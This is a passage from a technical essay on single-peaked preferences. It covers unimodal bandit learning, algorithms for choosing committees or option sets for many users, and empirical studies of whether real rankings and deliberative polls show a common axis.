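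Wang compared MINTS with OSUB, Paladino and colleagues' algorithm and a more general method on 12 arms, with 100 runs of 20,000 trials each. The noise was larger than any gap between the arms' average rewards. The other three methods had many more runs with very high regret than MINTS, which Wang attributes to their reliance on a single estimate of the best arm. When that estimate is wrong, they can stay near the wrong arm for a long time. Noise may not be the only cause, because the average rewards also had two flat stretches, and OSUB's guarantee assumes that they rise steadily toward the peak.

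### More than one peak

Local search can miss the highest peak when there is a valley. An algorithm that reaches 20 minutes, where Theo's average reward is 0.8, finds that both neighbouring lengths are worse. It may stay there without learning that 60 minutes would give 0.9. It would then lose 0.1 per trial, or 1,000 units over 10,000 trials, and the total loss would grow in proportion to T.

Réveillard and Combes study learners who know that the averages have at most a certain number of peaks. They prove that exploring only around each peak can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy. A learner that does this can rule out another peak elsewhere only by confirming that it has already found as many as the limit allows. Confirming a lesser peak that is only 0.01 higher than its neighbour takes about 100 times as many trials as when the difference is 0.1. Trying the distant arms directly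 may take far fewer trials. This problem does not arise with a single peak, because the only peak to confirm is the best arm itself.

### Finding the best arm and stopping

A producer may want to experiment for a while, choose one length and keep it. The producer then needs to identify the best arm in as few trials as possible, with the chance of error at most δ. The reward lost during the experiment doesn't matter.

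*Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits* (Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single peak helps a great deal when the producer wants to be almost certain. As δ approaches zero, the minimum number of trials grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), at a rate that depends only on the best arm and its neighbours. On a line, these are at most three arms, however many there are in total. The learner can stop once it is confident that an arm is better than its neighbours, because no other arm can then be the best.

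At ordinary levels of confidence, finding those three arms may be the hard part. Poiani and colleagues consider K possible cases, in each of which one arm has an average of Δ, all the others have an average of zero, and the noise has a variance of one. They prove that if δ is at most 1/4, any method needs at least K/(64Δ²) trials on average over the K cases. Doubling the number of arms therefore doubles this minimum. This is because trials of the inferior arms don't indicate where the best one is, as with the listener who likes 15 of 16 lengths equally.

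The regret from finding the right part of the axis does not contradict the lower bound, which describes total regret as T grows without limit. This part of the regret does not grow with T, so it eventually becomes small compared with ln T. It can still account for most of the total when there are many arms and few trials.

In Poiani and colleagues' experiments, the number of trials an algorithm needed also depended on how it used the single peak. They tested 100 arms whose averages fell by 0.2 to 0.3 with each step away from the best. The two methods that concentrate on an optimistic guess about the best arm needed the fewest trials. A third method also exploited the single peak but was required to try every arm from time to time. It needed more trials than an algorithm that ignored the axis, because it kept returning to obviously poor arms. When 100 of 101 arms had the same average and one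 was better, those extra trials did little harm, since the learner had to explore all the arms anyway.

If the producer can run only a fixed number of trials, the learner must choose an arm when they run out. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) gives a general way to convert methods that stop when they are confident into methods for a fixed number of trials, with guarantees that match up to logarithmic factors. Applied to one of Poiani and colleagues' algorithms, the conversion can give better guarantees than earlier fixed-budget methods for arms whose rewards have a single peak.

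## Choosing several options for many users, from 2013

Platforms and assemblies serve many people, so they often need several options. Suppose a producer can afford to make two of five episode lengths, and each listener gets whichever of the two they prefer. All five lengths cost the same and are numbered 1 to 5 from shortest to longest. The table shows the average rewards of four users.

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
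|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The best pair is 2 and 4. A and B get option 2, C and D get option 4, and the total reward is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.0.

In general there are U users and K options. Option k costs c_k, and the chosen set S may cost at most B. If θ_{u,k} is user u's average reward from option k, the aim is to find the affordable set with the highest total

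f(S) = Σᵤ max{θ_{u,k} : k in S}.

Here one can simply check all ten pairs. With 100 options and enough money for ten, there are about 17 trillion sets to check.

### Why the problem is hard without an axis

Suppose each user gets a reward of 1 from any option they like and 0 from the rest. The total is then the number of users who like at least one of the chosen options. Computer scientists call the task of maximizing this total the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total unless every problem in NP has a fast method (P = NP). Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that their problem includes maximum coverage as a special case, so the same limit applies, even if all the options cost the same.

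When costs are equal, a greedy method that keeps adding whichever option raises the total most reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose the budget allows ℓ options. At each step, adding all ℓ options of the best set would close the gap to the best total. Each addition is worth less to users who already have something good, so at least one of those options would close at least 1/ℓ of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After ℓ steps, at most (1 − 1/ℓ)^ℓ of the gap remains, which is less than 1/e. According to *Fair Knapsack* (Fluschnik, Skowron and colleagues, 2017), a more elaborate method gives the same guarantee when costs differ.

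The greedy method can miss the best set even when everyone has a single peak. Suppose two users have rewards of (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 1), and the budget allows two options. The middle option has the highest total, 1.2, so the greedy method picks it and then adds one of the ends, for a total of 1.6. Choosing both ends would give 2.

The problem is hard because several users can share an option. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that if each option could serve only one user and all options cost the same, standard methods for pairing people with items would quickly find the best assignment, even without ordering the options along an axis.

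### Representatives for voters on a line

Political scientists knew the equal-cost problem as a way to elect an assembly. Under the rule Chamberlin and Courant proposed in 1983, each voter's representative is the winner they like best, and the rule picks the assembly that minimises the voters' total misrepresentation. In the original version, a voter's misrepresentation is the number of candidates they rank above their representative. Minimising misrepresentation is the same problem as maximising reward. Some winners may represent many more voters than others, so Chamberlin and Courant suggested weighting each winner's vote in the assembly by the number of people they represent.

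Finding this committee is NP-hard in general, both for approval ballots and for rankings. *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2013) gives a fast method for voters with single-peaked preferences.

It works because we need to consider only the nearest chosen option on each side of a user's peak. If the peak lies between two neighbouring chosen options, any chosen option to the left of the left-hand neighbour is further from the peak on the same side, so it cannot be better. The same holds on the right. If all the chosen options are on one side of the peak, the nearest one is best. If the peak itself is chosen, the user gets it.

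Ben-Porat and colleagues overstate this fact when they introduce it, writing that each user should get the chosen option closest to their peak. One listener in an earlier example ranked the lengths 30, 45, 60, 20 and 10 minutes, in that order. If the producer makes only 20 and 60 minutes, 20 is closer to this listener's peak, but the listener prefers 60. The lemma Ben-Porat and colleagues then prove allows either neighbour, and their algorithm compares the two rewards.

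Betzler and colleagues build the committee from left to right. Let p be the rightmost member so far and i the next member added. A voter who prefers i to p must have a peak to the right of p, so p was their best representative until then. That voter gains the difference between their values for i and p, and nobody else gains anything. The total gain therefore depends only on p and i. In the table, adding option 4 when option 2 is the rightmost gains 0.6 for C and 0.3 for D, whether or not option 1 is already in the set.

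So a computer can calculate the gain for each pair once, then find the best committee of each size ending at each candidate. With n voters and m candidates, this takes time proportional to nm².

Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, cut the running time to almost proportional to the input size, nm. They treat the candidates as points on a route from left to right, where each jump from one chosen candidate to the next has a fixed value. Electing k people then means finding the best route with k stops. The jump values satisfy an inequality that lets known route-finding methods skip most pairs of candidates.

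### A table for the budget

Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm, SP-MATCHING, handles options with different whole-number costs. Let F(k, b) be the highest total reward of the users whose peaks are at or to the left of k, when k is the rightmost chosen option and the set costs at most b. If i is the chosen option just before k, adding k does not affect users with peaks at or to the left of i. Users with peaks after i, up to and including k, get the better of i and k. Therefore

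F(k, b) = max over i of [F(i, b − c_k) + Σ max{θ_{u,i}, θ_{u,k}}],

where the sum covers the users with i < p(u) ≤ k, and p(u) is the position of user u's peak. The maximum covers every i to the left of k that the budget allows alongside k. It also includes an imaginary option 0, with no cost and no reward, for the case in which k is the only option so far.

Users with peaks beyond the last chosen option all get that option, so the best total is the largest value of

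F(k, B) + Σ θ_{u,k},

where this sum covers the users with p(u) > k.

In the example, each option costs 1 and the budget is 2. The users' peaks are at 1, 2, 4 and 5.

| Rightmost option k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(k, 1) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| F(k, 2) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Best option before k | none | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Users with later peaks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
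| Total | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

To find F(4, 2), the algorithm tries each option before 4. With option 1, A's 0.9, B's 0.5 and C's 0.9 add up to 2.3. With option 2, F(2, 1) is 1.5 and C adds 0.9, which makes 2.4. With option 3, the total is 1.9. Option 2 is therefore the best choice. D's peak is at 5, beyond both 2 and 4, so D gets option 4 and adds 0.6. This brings the total to 3.0, the highest in the last row.

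Calculating the sums takes time proportional to K²U. The table has about KB entries, and each requires comparing up to K earlier options, so the algorithm takes time of order K²(U + B). With 100 options, 1,000 users and enough money for ten equally priced options, this is about ten million steps, whereas checking every set of ten would mean evaluating 17 trillion sets. The algorithm also finds the best set when the users' summed rewards have several peaks.

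### Unequal costs bring back the knapsack problem

The running time grows with the budget itself, not just with the number of digits needed to write it down. If a platform states its costs in cents instead of dollars, the table becomes 100 times as large.

Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose five options cost 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and each has one user, who gets a reward equal to its cost from that option and nothing from the others. These rewards are unimodal because each user's reward is zero except at one option. With a budget of 16, the platform can reach a total reward of 16 only if some of the costs add up to exactly 16. Deciding whether they do is the problem of the five shareholders who wanted to form two equal camps, which is NP-complete.

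More generally, the platform faces the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. Fluschnik and colleagues prove that this makes the task NP-hard even when preferences are single-peaked and single-crossing. In their proof, each option has a user who enjoys it far more than any other option, and that user's small rewards from the other options fall gradually on both sides of it.

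Fluschnik and colleagues index the table by total reward instead of budget. For each possible total, they record the lowest cost at which the platform can reach it, so their method is fast when rewards are small whole numbers, however large the budget is.

Gupta, Jain and Seetharaman (2022), in *More Effort Towards Multiagent Knapsack*, turn this into an approximation by rounding the rewards up to multiples of a small step. For 100 users and an allowed error of 1%, the step is 1/20,000 of the largest reward, so rounding adds at most 0.5% of the largest reward to the total. Any single option fits within the budget, so the best total is at least the largest reward, and the rounding error is at most 0.5% of the best total. The running time depends on the numbers of users and options and on the allowed error, but not on the budget. When rewards have a single peak, a fast method can therefore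 get as close to the best total as desired, whereas in general the limit is 63% of it.

### Other goals and other structures

A platform may want to make the least satisfied user as happy as possible, rather than maximize the total. Betzler and colleagues show that this is even easier on a line. Suppose the producer wants every user in the example to get at least 0.6. A will accept options 1 and 2, B will accept 2 and 3, and C and D will accept 4 and 5. Moving from left to right, the producer picks the last option that A will accept, option 2, which also satisfies B. C and D remain, and the last option they both accept is 5, so two options are enough. To give everyone 0.7, the producer would need three, since B accepts only option 2, C only 4 and D only 5.

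The problem gets harder if each representative must serve almost the same number of voters, as Burt Monroe proposed in 1995. When a popular representative has no room left, some voters may have to accept one who is not the nearest to them on either side. Betzler and colleagues prove that finding the best such committee can be NP-hard even with single-peaked preferences, when misrepresentation is measured in whole numbers and voters may be indifferent between candidates. They give a fast method for approval ballots, but leave open whether one exists when misrepresentation is measured by a candidate's place in each voter's ranking.

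Established politicians may have an agreed place on the axis while newcomers do not. A computer can then try every set of newcomers who might win. For each set, each voter is guaranteed at least the reward from their favourite newcomer in it. Raising all their lower rewards to this level cannot create a valley, so the single-peaked method can choose the other winners. With ten newcomers there are 1,024 sets to try. Sornat and colleagues prove that, if a common conjecture about logic problems is true, each additional newcomer must roughly double the time any method takes.

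Sornat and colleagues report that finding the best Chamberlin–Courant committee is NP-hard when preferences are single-peaked on a tree, but easy when they are single-peaked on a circle and voters cast approval ballots. This reverses the pattern for majority voting, where trees help and circles do not.

### Learning the table with a known axis

A platform usually has to learn what its users like. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, the platform chooses an affordable set of options in each of T rounds, gives every user one option from the set and observes each user's noisy reward, between 0 and 1. Their motivating example is a site that pays a few creators each day and shows each user the work of one of them. Regret is now the total over all users.

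Without any structure, no fast learner can bring its average regret per round to zero within a reasonable number of rounds, unless P = NP. Such a learner would have to choose nearly optimal sets along the way, which would beat the 63% limit. Researchers often compare the learner with half of the best total instead, because a greedy method can reach that, but a platform that always earned half of what it could would then have no regret.

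If the platform knows the axis and every user's peak, it can use the Match-via-Maximal (MvM) algorithm. For each user and option, MvM calculates an optimistic estimate, which is the average reward so far plus √(2 ln T / n), where n is how many times the user has tried the option. It then lowers any estimate that is higher than one nearer the peak. Suppose a user's peak is at option 4 and the estimates are 0.7, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. Option 1 cannot be better than option 2, so MvM lowers its estimate to 0.5.

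The resulting table is unimodal, and no table that fits both the data and the known peaks has a higher entry anywhere. MvM runs SP-MATCHING on it, uses the result for one round, and then updates the estimates.

When the true rewards are within the margins of error, the loss in each round is at most twice the sum of the users' margins. A user's margin for an option shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n trials, so the margins over those trials add up to about √n. A user's total over all K options is largest when the user tries them equally often, which gives K√(T/K) = √(TK). For U users, the regret is therefore of order U√(TK), apart from a factor of √(ln T).

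### Why an axis speeds up computation but not worst-case learning

A learner that can solve the NP-hard selection problem in every round achieves the same bound of U√(TK) without any axis. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that knowing the axis alone cannot improve this bound in the worst case.

In their example, each user gets a reward of 1/2 from every option except one, which is slightly better. These rewards are unimodal on any axis. As with a single user, trying the ordinary options gives no hint about where the better one is, and finding one user's favourite doesn't help find another's. If the budget covers all the options, the learner has to search separately for each user.

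With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, for instance, a user can try each option about 100 times. The average of 100 yes-or-no results is typically off by about 0.05, so an option that is better by 0.1 is hard to tell apart from those of the other 99 that get lucky results. A user who misses the better option in every round loses 1,000 units in total, which is √(TK).

For the same rewards, the lower bound for one user, which involves only the peak's neighbours, gives about 90 units over 10,000 trials. It leaves out the loss from finding the right part of the axis, which is on the order of 1,000 units. The worst-case bound includes this loss because it uses the hardest rewards for each fixed number of rounds. With more rounds, the advantage can be smaller, and the search again takes up most of the time. Requiring the rewards to rise strictly towards the peak would not help, because the slope could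 be too slight to detect.

SP-MATCHING gains so much from the axis because the rewards are already known. The algorithm can use the axis to skip comparisons, but not to determine a reward that nobody has measured.

Even a learner that knows every user's peak can have more to learn. In another of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples, one group of users has a favourite option that would use up the whole budget. The best set leaves it out and includes a cheaper option on each side of it. The learner must find out separately for each user which of those two is better, losing about √T in reward per user and U√T in total.

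Ben-Porat and colleagues also give a minimum of √(TK) for known peaks, but their example does not support it. Two users have their peaks at opposite ends of the axis, and the budget allows one option per round. One user gets a slightly higher reward from every option up to a hidden point, and the other from that point onwards, so only the option at the hidden point gives both users the higher reward. They treat this as a search among K unrelated options, but the learner sees the two rewards separately, and which one is higher shows the direction of the hidden point. The learner can therefore halve the range repeatedly, as in a search for one listener's peak.

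### When the axis is unknown

If the platform knows neither the axis nor the peaks, it can use Explore-then-Match-and-Commit (EMC), which gives every user each option N times and averages the results. EXTRACT-ORDER then finds an axis on which the averages are nearly single-peaked, and the algorithm fills in the remaining valleys. Finally, it runs SP-MATCHING once and keeps its output for the rest of the rounds.

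Exploring takes KN rounds and adds at most UKN to the regret. The errors in the averages shrink as 1/√N, but EXTRACT-ORDER can multiply them by about K, so the later rounds can add up to about UKT/√N. These two amounts are roughly equal when N is about T^(2/3), which gives a regret of order UKT^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

| What the learner knows | Regret of a fast algorithm | Proven minimum in the worst case |
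|---|---|---|
| Axis and peaks | U√(TK) | U√T |
| Neither | UKT^(2/3) | U√(TK) |

In the second row, with 20 options and a million rounds, UKT^(2/3) is about 45 times U√(TK), ignoring constants and logarithms. An algorithm with unlimited computing time could reach U√(TK), so any remaining gap would come from the difficulty of the computation.

The obvious way to close the gap is to use optimism, as MvM does. When the axis is unknown, this means finding the highest total possible across all tables that fit the data and are single-peaked on some axis. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than 3/4 of that total, even when the assignment of options to users is fixed.

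The proof uses the puzzle of putting items in a row so that b lies between a and c for as many of the given triples (a, b, c) as possible. Each triple becomes two users who like b a great deal. The first has option a and is known to dislike c, while the second has option c and is known to dislike a. If b lies between a and c, both users may like the option they have, and the pair can contribute 2. If c lies between a and b, the first user must also dislike a, or there would be a valley at c. If a lies between b and c, the second user must likewise dislike c. In either of the last two cases, the pair contributes only about 1. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the triples can be satisfied from those in which only about half can. The first kind allows about 2 per triple and the second about 1.5, a ratio of 3/4.

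This blocks one route to a lower regret, but some other fast algorithm might still reach U√(TK). Ben-Porat and colleagues leave that question open.

If no user is nearly indifferent between two options, the platform can explore until it recovers a true axis and then switch to MvM. If Δ is the smallest gap between any user's rewards for two options, the regret is of order U(√(TK) + K/Δ²). But with many users, Δ is likely to be tiny. If 100 users each have 20 rewards spread at random between 0.2 and 0.9, the smallest gap is almost always below 0.0001, which makes K/Δ² more than two billion. The algorithm therefore stops looking for an axis after about KT^(2/3) rounds and uses EMC instead.

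If the true rewards fit a common axis only after changes of up to γ per entry, a version of EMC has additional regret of order γUKT. This additional regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so more data does not remove it. The proof limits it to 4Kγ per user per round. With 20 options, that limit is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 when γ = 0.001, but 0.8 when γ = 0.01, which guarantees very little.

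### What the simulations found

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten random tables with 100 users and 20 options, running each table ten times. For each user they drew 20 average rewards between 0.2 and 0.9, put the highest at a random position and arranged the rest to decrease on both sides. Each actual reward was 0 or 1, drawn to match its average. Every option cost 1 and the budget was 10. They gave MvM the true axis and peaks and ran it for 100,000 rounds. For EMC they shuffled the options and ran between 100,000 and a million rounds.

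They measured how fast regret grew by fitting it to a power of the number of rounds. For MvM the exponent was between 0.388 and 0.434, below the 0.5 in the worst-case bound, so ten times as many rounds multiplied the regret by about 2.4 to 2.7. For EMC the exponent was 0.694, slightly above the predicted 2/3, and ten times as many rounds multiplied the regret by about 4.9.

The result for EMC may mostly reflect how long it explored. The theorem sets N at T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3). If the simulations used this value, EMC explored for about 97,000 of the first 100,000 rounds, and for about 480,000 rounds in the runs of a million. Between those two points, the exploration time alone grows as T to the power 0.693, almost exactly the measured power. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence of how good the final assignments were. The theory doesn't help either, because with 20 options and a million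 rounds its guarantee on the depth of valleys is above 1, the largest possible reward.

The simulations also did not include an algorithm that ignores the axis, so they do not show how much the single-peaked structure helped. All the tables were exactly single-peaked, and how much worse the results would be on other tables remains untested.

### Fair committees

Maximising f(S) gives no extra options to larger groups. Fluschnik and colleagues imagine six groups of voters, with 300, 200, 100, 1, 1 and 1 members, who each like only their own group's projects. There is money for six equally priced projects. If a plan's score counts only each voter's favourite funded project, the best plan funds one project per group, so a group of one gets as many projects as the group of 300. If the score counts every funded project each voter likes, the best plan gives all six to the largest group.

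Fluschnik and colleagues propose a compromise that maximises the product of voters' scores instead of the sum. Each voter's score is one plus their total reward from the funded projects. In the example, the three large groups get three, two and one projects, in proportion to their size. But finding the best plan under this rule is NP-hard even if preferences are single-peaked, all costs are equal and every reward is a whole number from 0 to 6.

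In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections*, Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026) use lotteries to choose committees. They want both the candidates' chances of election and every committee the lottery might produce to be fair. Each voter's total reward is again the sum of their rewards from all the winners.

They require the chances to satisfy core stability. A group with a third of the voters, for example, has a claim to a third of the seats, and it must not be able to use those seats, or chances of seats, in a way that all its members prefer. They require the committees to satisfy, among other things, justified representation. If a group is large enough to deserve one seat, and one candidate would give every member a reward of at least τ, then at least one member must get τ or more from the committee.

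Two voters with the earlier rewards of (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 1) show that these two aims can conflict. With two seats, each voter deserves one, and justified representation requires each to get a reward of at least 1. Only the committee of the two outer candidates meets this requirement, so the lottery must always choose it. But both voters would prefer to elect the middle candidate and toss a coin between the outer candidates for the other seat, which would give each voter 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 on average.

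Avramidis and colleagues resolve the conflict by relaxing one aim or the other. If the chances of election must be exactly core stable, they use systematic rounding, a method from statistics, to turn those chances into committees. For k seats, they divide a line of length k among the candidates in the order of the axis, giving each a stretch as long as their chance of election. They pick a random starting point between 0 and 1 and elect the candidates whose stretches contain that point or any point a whole number of steps beyond it. In the example, the stretches are 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. A starting point of 0.2 elects the first and middle candidates, and one of 0.7 elects the middle and last.

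If an unbroken stretch of the axis should win 2.6 seats on average, it always wins at least two. A single-peaked voter's top candidates form such a stretch, whether we count the top two or the top ten. Avramidis and colleagues prove that every voter therefore either gets at least their average reward or would exceed it with one more candidate. This makes each committee core stable up to one candidate, which means that if a group could do better by filling its share of the seats itself, adding a single candidate to the committee would be enough to make at least one member prefer it to the group's choice. When voters simply approve an interval of candidates, the committees are exactly core stable.

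If justified representation must hold exactly, core stability can hold only approximately. Avramidis and colleagues give a lottery in which no group can use its share of the seats to more than double every member's average reward. In general, no factor smaller than two is possible. In their example, voters are arranged in a row. Each has a favourite candidate worth 1 and shares a slightly less valuable candidate with each neighbour. Justified representation requires the committee to consist of all the favourites, so everyone gets 1. With many voters, those in the middle of the row could use their seats for the shared candidates and get almost 2 each.

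## Evidence on whether real preferences have one peak

A group's preferences might share an axis by chance. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) calculates how likely this is when every voter picks a ranking at random.

| Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% | under 0.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.02% | about 0.00001% at most |

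With three options, a common axis exists when there is at least one option that nobody ranks last. If ten voters rank the options at random, the probability that nobody ranks a given option last is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the three options is about 5%. With 25 voters, it is about one in 8,400.

Five options can be arranged along 60 axes, counting mirror images once, and each axis fits 16 of the 120 possible rankings. The chance that five voters with random rankings all fit the same axis is at most 60 × (16/120)⁵, or about 0.25%. For ten voters and ten options, the same calculation gives less than 10⁻³². A real profile of even modest size that is single-peaked is therefore unlikely to be so by chance.

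Real voters don't choose at random, and some of them think alike. Lackner and Lackner also study a model in which rankings cluster around a reference ranking, and each swap of neighbouring options away from it multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed number between 0 and 1. When that number is 0.05, the probability that 50 voters ranking five options have a common axis is at least 49%, but almost everyone then has nearly the same ranking. At 0.3, the proven minimum falls to about three in a billion. Lackner and Lackner cite estimates of the number from real data that range from 0.7 to almost 1.

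### Partial agreement

Majority voting can work well with much less agreement than this. In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi proposed measuring how close a profile is to single-peaked by the largest share of voters whose preferences fit one axis. He found that cycles become less likely as this share rises. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in a million random profiles of three options.

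An example with three options on the axis A, B, C shows why. Only two rankings don't fit this axis, and both put B last. Suppose that 751 of 1,001 voters fit the axis, and that each of them is equally likely to have any of the four rankings that fit. Three of those four put B above A, so about 563 voters prefer B to A, and about 563 prefer B to C for the same reason. B needs 501 votes to win each contest, and the chance of falling short in either is less than one in a million. In a large enough electorate, B is almost certain to win both contests whenever the share of voters who fit the axis is above two-thirds.

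This makes cycles unlikely but does not rule them out. In the earlier cycle with 101 voters, 100 shared an axis. The cycle arose because those 100 split evenly between two rankings, which would almost never happen if each voter chose at random among the four.

### Collections of real rankings

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, collected 7,582 sets of rankings. Most come from outside ordinary elections, with "voters" that include weeks of the tennis season, stages of the Tour de France, media outlets that rank college football teams, and measures of quality of life in different cities.

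Many of the original rankings were incomplete, so Boehmer and Schaar deleted voters and options until every remaining voter ranked every remaining option. They kept the elections that still had at least 15 options. For their main tests, they drew 500 smaller elections from each of 12 datasets. Each smaller election had 15 options and 30 votes picked at random, and the same vote could appear more than once.

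Of these 6,000 test elections, 79 (1.3%) were single-peaked, and 77 of those came from weekly rankings of Ultimate Fighting Championship fighters, which change little from week to week. The 500 test elections based on UFC rankings came from only 31 original elections, so they are far from independent.

In 78 of the 79 single-peaked elections, every voter had the same favourite. A unanimous favourite wins every pairwise vote whether or not there is an axis, so those elections would have had a winner without single-peaked preferences. The rankings were also very similar lower down. In 86% of the single-peaked elections, the 30 votes disagreed with the best compromise ranking on fewer than 50 comparisons in total, an average of fewer than two of the 105 pairs per voter.

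Few of the test elections were close to single-peaked either. Deleting up to four of the 15 options made only about 15% of them single-peaked, and deleting up to ten made 56% single-peaked. When Boehmer and Schaar deleted voters instead, they had to remove up to 23 of the 30 voters in each election to make half of the elections single-peaked.

Nobody would expect a series of bicycle races to rank the riders along a common axis, but the studies of human preferences that Boehmer and Schaar cite found even less single-peakedness. Nicholas Mattei found that 0.03% of the profiles he built from Netflix users' preferences among three or four films were single-peaked. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier studied two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters. In both, they would have had to delete over 95% of the voters to leave a single-peaked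 profile.

These results make it hard to defend the claim that large groups ranking many options have exactly single-peaked preferences. They are less decisive about approximate single-peakedness. Counting deleted voters is a harsh test when there are 15 options, because someone who swaps two options near the bottom of an otherwise suitable ranking counts as much as someone who ranks at random. Counting swaps instead might show that preferences are closer to single-peaked. The collections also contain few cases where one would expect an axis, such as a choice between five levels of a tax.

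Sui and co-authors found that the Irish ballots were much closer to single-peaked in two dimensions than in one. That fits the idea that voters care about more than one thing, but with two dimensions, single-peaked preferences no longer guarantee that majority voting avoids cycles.

### Majority winners without an axis

Few of Boehmer and Schaar's test elections were single-peaked, but 86% had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had an option that tied at least one pairwise vote but lost none, which can easily happen with 30 voters. The share with a Condorcet winner was about 96% in the datasets where voters largely agreed, but only 37% for the city rankings, which combine measures that often conflict. Big cities, for example, tend to have both more hospitals and more pollution.

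Cycles seem to be rarer still when people vote. Boehmer and Schaar cite a 2014 study by Popov, Popova and Regenwetter in which 6.7% of the elections in one dataset had no Condorcet winner, compared with fewer than 0.3% in each of the other datasets.

Majority winners can exist far more often than common axes because a single stray ballot can rule out an axis, while a cycle requires a large part of the electorate. For a cycle among three options, majorities must prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No voter can agree with all three majorities or disagree with all three, because their own ranking would then be circular, so every voter agrees with one or two. Three majorities require an average of more than 1.5 agreements per voter, so more than half the voters must agree with two, which means ranking the options abc, bca or cab. Even then, there is no cycle if more than half the electorate shares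 one of these rankings, because that ranking then decides every majority vote.

Lackner and Lackner use a model in which all ways of dividing the voters among the six rankings are equally likely. For 101 voters, their formulas give about a 0.5% chance of a common axis and a 94% chance of a Condorcet winner. As the number of voters grows, the first chance falls to zero and the second approaches 15/16.

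Weaker conditions such as value restriction may explain some of the winners in real data. Boehmer and Schaar report that value-restricted profiles are quite common in their collection.

### Does discussion bring people closer to one axis?

If people start with different ideas about what is at stake, talking might help them see the options in the same order. List and colleagues tested this with deliberative polls, in which organisers interview a random sample of the public and then invite them to discuss an issue over a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with neutral moderators and question panels of experts and policy makers. They then answer the original questions again.

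The data come from nine polls on 13 issues. Six were about electricity in Texas. The others were about whether Australia should become a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut. Each poll had 132 to 343 participants, who ranked three to five options on each issue.

List and colleagues used Niemi's measure, the largest share of participants whose preferences have one peak along the same axis. That share rose by ten percentage points on average, but the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

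| Issues | Share before | Average change | Change for the better informed | Change for the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little attention (7 issues) | 49% | +14.1 | +20.9 | +13.3 |
| Moderate attention (3 issues) | 31% | +11.6 | +13.0 | +10.3 |
| A lot of attention (3 issues) | 75% | −0.6 | +8.1 | −10.6 |

The last two columns divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly after the weekend. They cover only the ten issues for which there were enough questions, including four of the seven in the first row.

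The 75% in the last row is weaker evidence of single-peakedness than it looks, because all three of those issues had only three options. With three options and no reported ties, at least one of the three possible axes must fit two-thirds or more of any group. The minimum falls to one-third with four options and two-fifteenths with five. List and colleagues made a rough adjustment for this, and the little-discussed issues still changed most.

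The biggest change was on whether the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options had an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to a state requirement. The share of participants whose rankings fit this order rose from 52% to 80%. The share also rose by nine to 14 points even when Texans ranked broad goals for electricity that have no obvious order, such as low cost, a clean environment and reliable supply.

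In Australia the share of people whose rankings fit the group's best axis fell from 83% to 78%, partly because that axis changed. Before the discussion, the middle option was a republic with a directly elected president. Afterwards it was a republic whose parliament appoints the president, which also replaced direct election as the Condorcet winner. Someone who kept a ranking that suited only the old axis no longer counted as fitting. The share fell from 86% to 68% among the less informed but rose from 79% to 88% among the better informed.

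Participants' favourites became more diverse, rather than converging, on nine of the 13 issues. The probability that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite fell by about five percentage points on average.

There is also some evidence that the discussion itself caused the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Most or all of each group's movement on revenue sharing happened while the group was discussing it.

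The evidence about learning is weaker because nobody assigned participants at random to be well informed. Those who knew more at the end may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they filled in the questionnaire.

All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend's discussions, and all still had one afterward. This includes a question with five options where only 24% of participants fit the best axis at the start. Discussion did change the winner on eight of the issues.

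### How much people have to agree on

List and colleagues partly attribute the movement towards one axis to what List calls meta-agreement, which means agreeing on what a choice is about without agreeing on what to choose. People who discuss energy might learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between, and come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how close they are to it.

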